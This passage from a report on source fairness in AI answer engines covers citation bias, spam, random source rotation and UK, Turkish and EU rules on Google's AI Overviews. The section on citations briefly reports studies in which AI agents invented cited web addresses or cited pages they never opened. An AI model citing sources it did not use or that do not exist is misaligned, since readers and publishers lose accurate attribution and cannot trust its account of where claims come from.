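That conclusion fits the articles better than the titles. For geography titles, the gap narrowed in 18 of 24 comparisons. Some of the gaps may also be noise, because each geography group has only about 36 questions on average. For geography articles, retrieval also widened the gaps between first-letter groups, although a subject's first letter shouldn't matter much.

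The link with exposure is weaker still. In some tests, groups whose documents reached the model more often also had better answers about them, and in others they had worse ones. Each correlation compares only four groups, so a strong correlation in either direction can easily arise by chance. Answers about a group that start out poor may also improve a lot with just a few documents. The study didn't change the groups' exposure and measure the effect, so it can't establish whether more exposure for neglected sources improves answers about them.

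### From reading to citing

Equal access to the model doesn't guarantee equal citations, because models also favour familiar websites and brands. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected 143,249 answers to questions about US home internet over 90 days, and a smaller set about business software. ChatGPT favoured websites already familiar to it, and 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. In controlled experiments, changing only the brand names reordered its rankings of products with identical facts.

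None of the fair-retrieval experiments described here tried to correct this at the writing stage. One option is to shuffle the pages, hide the sources' names while the model writes, and restore the names when adding the links. This might reduce the advantage of famous names with little harm to the answers, as long as the engine had already screened out unreliable sources. Hiding the names could make an answer worse if the model needs to know where a claim comes from, for example to weigh a manufacturer's claim against an independent test.

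Adding missing citations after an answer is written seems less promising. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) cites an evaluation in which systems that retrieved documents before writing had 54% to 70% citation faithfulness, while adding sources to finished text was largely ineffective. The paper's own method removes one passage at a time, records how much the model's output changes, and trains a reranker to favour influential passages. This method is meant to improve citation quality rather than fairness, and it could concentrate exposure further if the model relies more on familiar sources.

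### Answers that change

If an engine draws sources at random, two people who ask the same question may get different answers. This is generally a weak objection, because the sources of AI answers already change considerably between runs. A planned draw would replace some of that accidental variation with variation that spreads exposure. An engine could also keep each user's draw fixed, as Singh and Joachims suggested for ranked lists.

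A more worrying problem is that average quality can hide bad answers. A system that gives everyone a slightly worse answer can have the same average score as one that gives one person in twenty a useless answer. Kim and Diaz report averages, so their results don't show which of these happened. Before using random draws, an engine's owner should check the worst answers as well as the average. Medical questions also need the strict threshold described earlier.

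### Spam and copied pages

Random turns can reward anyone who publishes many pages, as in Patro and colleagues' example of duplicated items. A fixed ranking has the same weakness, since A's owner could take both places by posting a single copy. In either case, the engine should treat near-identical pages as one candidate before it chooses. It needs a separate check for exact copies, because the method that found "George V" penalizes near-duplicates but not identical pages. These checks fail if a language model rewrites each copy thoroughly, so a large spam operation could still gain.

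Honest publishers also respond to the ranking rule, and strict relevance ranking can keep them rewriting their pages. In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) propose two other families of ranking rules that let publishers settle on final versions.

Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* that strict relevance ranking leads publishers to imitate the pages at the top. Diversifying the results can reduce this imitation, but the two common methods they analysed may leave publishers rewriting their pages indefinitely. They also designed diversity-based ranking rules that guarantee stability. These are mathematical results about publishers who know the ranking rule and compete for one query, so they can guide tests but don't predict what would happen on the web.

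### Unknown groups

FARO and Tikoo's methods need group labels, which web engines often lack. Plackett-Luce sampling works without labels, but it can leave a group's low share of exposure unchanged.

A reasonable compromise is to use individual draws everywhere and check group shares on a sample of sources whose owners have been identified. The result depends on how the groups are chosen. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* found different patterns of unfairness when it grouped providers by catalogue size and when it grouped them by how often users interacted with them. It also found that a method can lower total inequality while reducing only the gaps between groups or only the gaps within them.

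Engines also have less data on the merit of sources that few people visit. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a fairness requirement gives a ranking system a reason to collect more. A job site can do well by always recommending a candidate from a group it has good data on, so it gains little by learning about anyone else. If it has to give a fair chance to candidates whose merit is uncertain, poor estimates do more damage to its results. Similarly, an engine that had to rotate in small sites would have a stronger reason to test which of them were good.

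### Citations for show

An engine could meet an exposure target by adding links that had no effect on the answer, and more links can mean more bad ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for eight ordinary search-based models. But OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% while giving 41 links per question, so long source lists can be fairly reliable.

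An answer engine can cite a working link without having opened the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave models identical search results and found that they answered between 2.6% and 76% of questions without opening any page, depending on the model. Citations were unfaithful 6.4% of the time when a model had read only snippets and 1.6% of the time when it had opened a page. Superficial checks, such as whether a link works, can miss inaccurate citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that as they searched more, their cited claims became less accurate, while superficial measures hardly changed.

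An exposure target should count a citation only if the page supports the text beside it. The engine's owner could also regenerate a sample of answers without one of the cited pages to see whether the answers change. But if two pages give the same advice, removing either one may not change the answer, even though the model used both.

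## What does the law require of answer engines towards their sources?

The laws, orders and cases described here variously give sources the right to opt out, to be credited, to be treated equally, to be paid or to receive information. None entitles a source to a particular share of an answer engine's citations. Most bind only Google, because they are based on its power over ordinary search.

The most detailed rules are British. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements (CRs) on it. Two of the requirements it imposed in June 2026 concern sources. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* covers how Google uses and credits web content in its AI features, and its *Fair ranking CR notice* covers how Google ranks that content. Google has until 17 December 2026 to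 comply with the ranking requirement, according to the CMA's summary, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

| Rule or case | Binds or targets | Protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK publisher requirement | Google | Anyone who publishes on the web | In force since 3 December 2026; page-level opt-outs due by 3 March 2027 |
| UK fair-ranking requirement | Google | Anyone who publishes on the web | In force from 17 December 2026 |
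| Turkish interim order | Google | News publishers | Adopted on 8 October 2026 |
| EU competition investigation | Google | Web publishers and YouTube creators | Opened in December 2025 |
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Large "gatekeeper" platforms, including Google | Rivals of the gatekeeper's own services | Applies to Google since March 2024 |
| German media treaty, Section 94 | Large media intermediaries | Journalistic content | In force since November 2020 |

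### A right to leave

Before June 2026, a publisher could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by limiting its snippets in ordinary results too, or by leaving Google Search. Under the UK requirement, Google must let publishers withhold content from the training and grounding of its AI services without having to do either. For grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode, publishers must be able to withhold a whole directory of a site or a single page. The requirement covers publishers anywhere in the world, but only for what Google shows to people in the UK.

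Google may not penalize a publisher for opting out, for example by ranking its pages lower. According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, a publisher that opts out shouldn't lose its snippets either. But Google doesn't have to remove text that it has already added to its models. It can't knowingly pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can use open-source datasets that contain legally obtained copies of the same pages.

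The protection against lower ranking also has a weakness. The notes rule out ranking signals meant to demote pages that have opted out, but also state that Google may not be able to control every side effect. A publisher that fell from third place to sixth after opting out might therefore struggle to prove a breach.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the decision, records that publishers had asked for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode. Without them, a publisher that feels it has to appear in AI Overviews must accept AI Mode as well. Google replied that the two features increasingly work as one, and the CMA decided that more controls would add complexity without clear evidence of a need.

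Many publishers also wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as the controls but less proportionate, partly because someone would still have to check how Google used the pages it collected.

Google argued that page-level controls would mean costly recrawling, but the CMA saw no evidence of this. Google also opposed separate controls for training and grounding in products outside search, such as Gemini, and the CMA didn't require them. Google said publishers could "free-ride" by allowing the grounding that brings them visitors and refusing the training that makes the products possible.

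On the day of the decision, Google said it would start testing a new control for website owners (Ponsford, 2026, *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content*). Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

Turkey's order is shorter. On 2 November 2026 the Turkish Competition Authority announced an investigation into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, along with interim measures that its board had adopted on 8 October. Google must let news publishers decide whether its AI features use their content, without affecting their visibility or indexing elsewhere on Google. The announcement gives no deadline or technical method, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*. The order covers only news publishers, so a retired coach who blogs about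 running shoes would have a right to opt out in the UK but probably not in Turkey.

French publishers, who have brought their own complaint, can cite an earlier decision from March 2024, in which the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to news publishers. Google had used their content for its chatbot Bard without telling them, and at first gave them no way to refuse without affecting how their content appeared in its other services.

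In its search monopoly case against Google, the US government asked for a publisher opt-out, but Judge Amit Mehta declined to order one in his September 2025 ruling on remedies. The ruling restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts and required it to share some search data with competitors.

### Does leaving help if rivals stay?

A publisher that opts out of overviews on its own probably gains little. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that the first ordinary result loses far more clicks to an overview than a citation in it brings. The publisher would give up the few clicks from its citation and would recover the clicks lost to the overview only if Google stopped showing it, which is unlikely while rivals' pages can support the same answer.

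Some respondents told the CMA that publishers may feel unable to opt out because overviews are so prominent. The CMA still expects the requirement to improve publishers' bargaining position, and says it will watch whether Google makes more deals with them. Stronger bargaining power is the best argument for an opt-out, but publishers gain it only if Google needs their content. A site with the only long-term test of a particular shoe could withhold that page and ask for payment, while a newspaper whose facts appear in many other outlets has much less to bargain with.

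Because the UK rule covers publishers everywhere, a site that opts out won't lose readers to foreign rivals that can't, though it may lose them to rivals that choose to stay in. Google may also tell publishers about the benefits of staying in and negotiate agreements with them about their use of the controls. Large publishers could therefore sell their consent, while small ones just stay in or opt out.

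### A right to be credited

Under the publisher requirement, Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and to give users a clear way to reach that content. When it displays links, Google may take account of the user's experience, design and "source diversity", but it has no separate duty to achieve diversity.

The CMA's draft would have gone further. It required "sufficient" attribution, and its notes referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to the response. Google objected that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA removed "significant contribution" because the phrase was ambiguous and because it is technically difficult to determine which sources contributed significantly. The problems with entailment models confirm that difficulty. But the change leaves publishers without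 a clear right to a link when their pages shape an answer.

Many publishers wanted "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. The final text sets no number, size or position for links, so it doesn't clearly prevent Google from moving source icons to the bottom of an overview. The CMA was reluctant to prescribe a design that might make the feature worse for users or hold back new ideas.

Google must explain how it chooses what to attribute, how it monitors accuracy and what publishers can do about mistakes. It doesn't have to run a dedicated complaints process, which the CMA considered too burdensome for an index of billions of websites. If feedback doesn't fix Google's mistake, the publisher can withdraw the page. That stops further misattribution, but the publisher also loses its citation.

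### A right to equal treatment

The fair-ranking requirement comes closest to a rule about exposure. Google must use objective and non-discriminatory criteria when it ranks and presents organic (unpaid) results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. It may not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another commercial arrangement with it, has opted out of AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. A licensing deal therefore shouldn't improve a publisher's position among the links in an overview, although Google can still pay for content.

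Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as equivalent services from other companies. This matters because AI Overviews cited YouTube, which Google owns, for more queries than ordinary search did. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google can build a flights module that contains only its own data, but it must rank that module fairly against other results.

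When Google introduces a new feature, it may depart from this rule about its own services for up to six months, as far as testing requires. In Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*, Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association objects that this gives Google "too much room" while AI search is changing quickly. Six months is a long time in this market, and Google can ask for an extension. But the exemption doesn't let Google favour advertisers or punish publishers that opt out.

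Respondents asked the CMA to define "objective" and to require the same criteria for different outside businesses, not just for Google and its rivals. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the word was clear enough and that the existing text already covered the second request. The notes give relevance, quality and user context as examples of acceptable criteria. It is unclear whether a model's preference for familiar names would count as a judgement of quality or as discrimination.

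Equal treatment of this kind doesn't produce equal exposure. Google would probably comply even if its model never received shoe pages C and D, as long as it applied the same criteria to all four pages.

The owners of C and D would also have trouble complaining. Google must let publishers report harm to a UK market from a significant change in ranking, but the owner of a site that Google has always ignored has no recent change to report. The process also excludes complaints that only concern one publisher's position relative to another's. Google has to send the feedback to the CMA if at least 50 publishers respond within 30 business days. Separate brands within one company count as different publishers, so a large group could supply most of the 50, while independent sites would have to find one another first.

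Turkey's order also forbids discrimination among news publishers. The preliminary inquiry examined whether Google treated publishers differently when selecting or licensing their content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. This bears more directly on who gets cited than anything in the British feedback process. The board found strong grounds to suspect discriminatory and exploitative conduct, according to Haberler's *Rekabet Kurulu Google'a yapay zeka hizmetlerinde soruşturma açtı, geçici tedbir aldı* (2026), but that suspicion is only a basis for interim measures. If the full investigation finds a violation, Google could be fined and required to change its conduct, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google’s AI-generated summaries*.

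Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies, and requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. The law's definition of ranking applies even if the user sees only one result, so it could plausibly cover a written answer. It is less clear whether an AI Overview is a separate Google service that competes with publishers or just another way of showing search results. If it is just a display format, putting it at the top may not count as self-preference. The European Commission was already investigating Google's compliance with the self-preference rule when the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) appeared in January.

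German media law aims to protect diversity of opinion rather than competition. Section 94 of the Interstate Media Treaty forbids intermediaries with a strong influence on the visibility of journalistic content from discriminating against that content. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if those criteria systematically and unfairly hinder some content.

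That second test could apply to a rule that Google enforces consistently but that keeps small newspapers out. However, the treaty defines a media intermediary as a service that selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into an overall offering of its own. An answer engine's owner could argue that a written answer does combine it, and so isn't covered. The links beside the answer fit the definition more easily.

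### A right to payment

Turkey's order has the clearest language on payment. It requires Google's terms to reflect the real economic value of news publishers' content, according to Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (2026). The published terms don't explain how to calculate that value. The method matters because rewarding the first publisher of a fact gives very different results from splitting the money among everyone who repeats it.

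The UK has no payment rule yet. In January 2026 the CMA planned to wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding on fair terms for content. Publishers asked it to move faster. After Google announced further AI changes to search in May, the CMA said it would bring the work forward if needed.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers a right over online uses of their articles. The right doesn't cover links, very short extracts or bare facts, so a company whose AI overview restates a newspaper's findings in new words may owe the newspaper nothing. One response to the CMA argued that publishers' weak bargaining position against Google had undermined the right in practice.

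The European Commission's competition investigation into Google could lead to stronger duties. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, or gives itself privileged access to their content that puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). The Commission's concerns include a lack of appropriate compensation. A Google spokesperson told DW that the complaint "risks stifling innovation" in a highly competitive market. The law firm Loyens & Loeff (2025) notes that opening an investigation doesn't prejudge its outcome.

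Publishers in Brazil and India raised related complaints before AI Overviews existed. Brazil's competition authority opened an inquiry into Google's display of news content in 2019. India's authority ordered an investigation in January 2022, after digital news publishers complained about their share of advertising revenue.

### Engines other than Google

The British requirements don't cover ChatGPT search, Perplexity or Copilot, because the CMA has designated only Google. Google's Gemini assistant falls under the opt-out rule but not the rules on attribution and fair ranking, which apply to AI features within search. Turkey's order also names only Google.

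Google complained that parts of the publisher requirement could restrict it more heavily than its close AI rivals. There is good reason for a special opt-out rule for Google, because a publisher can block a smaller engine's crawler without losing its place in Google Search, whereas Google could use its control of search to penalize publishers that opt out. The case for a special attribution rule is much weaker, since readers of ChatGPT need accurate links as much as readers of AI Overviews do.

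More general laws fill part of the gap. EU copyright law lets rights holders object to text and data mining by any company, but for online content they must do so in a machine-readable form. The German treaty generally applies to intermediaries with at least a million monthly users in Germany, so it could cover a popular chatbot with search that meets its definition of an intermediary. But fairer ranking at Google would do little for a publisher that another engine doesn't cite, because different engines cite such different sources.

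### A right to information

Google must give each publisher data on its impressions, clicks and click-through rate in Google's AI search features, separate from ordinary search. Google added the click data to Search Console in the month the requirement came into force. It doesn't have to report AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. Publishers wanted separate figures because the two features may send them different numbers of readers, but Google argued that such data would be volatile and less useful.

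Google must also give publishers a way to identify visits that come from its AI features. Publishers can then check their own records to see whether those visitors stay longer, subscribe or buy something, instead of relying on Google's claim that the quality of clicks has risen. The CMA preferred this to a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more.

Google must publish its ranking criteria and policies in enough detail for publishers to spot possible discrimination. It must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can act on, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. It can withhold information that would help people manipulate the results or that would significantly harm its legitimate business interests. Google offered to publish a version of its internal policy on composing the results page and an explanation of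 how it presents results fairly in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

This helps individual publishers more than auditors. A publisher can see its own citations but not its rivals', so it can't calculate a Gini coefficient or tell whether small sites as a group are at a disadvantage. Auditors also still lack a list of the pages the model received but didn't cite.

Google will report to the CMA every six months in the first year and then normally once a year. The reports will include data on how publishers use the controls, and the CMA may look at how many links AI responses contain. Neither measure shows how evenly Google spreads those links. The detailed reports will be confidential, though the CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary or redacted version of each. Several respondents asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA decided this was unnecessary because it could demand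 information or commission an expert report later.

Other data-sharing rules mainly serve competitors. The US ruling gives qualified rivals some of Google's search data, and the Commission has proposed Digital Markets Act measures that would also make Google share search data with competitors, according to Digital Watch's *Google faces renewed EU scrutiny over AI competition*. A rival could use such data to build a better engine, but would have little reason to publish an audit of which sources get cited.

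Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act may be the most promising route for independent auditors. It lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to media pluralism. A study of whether AI answers exclude local newspapers could plausibly qualify. The researchers would need the pages retrieved for a sample of questions, the pages passed to the model and the links shown to readers. They would have to justify their need for the data and keep it secure, and the company could ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets.
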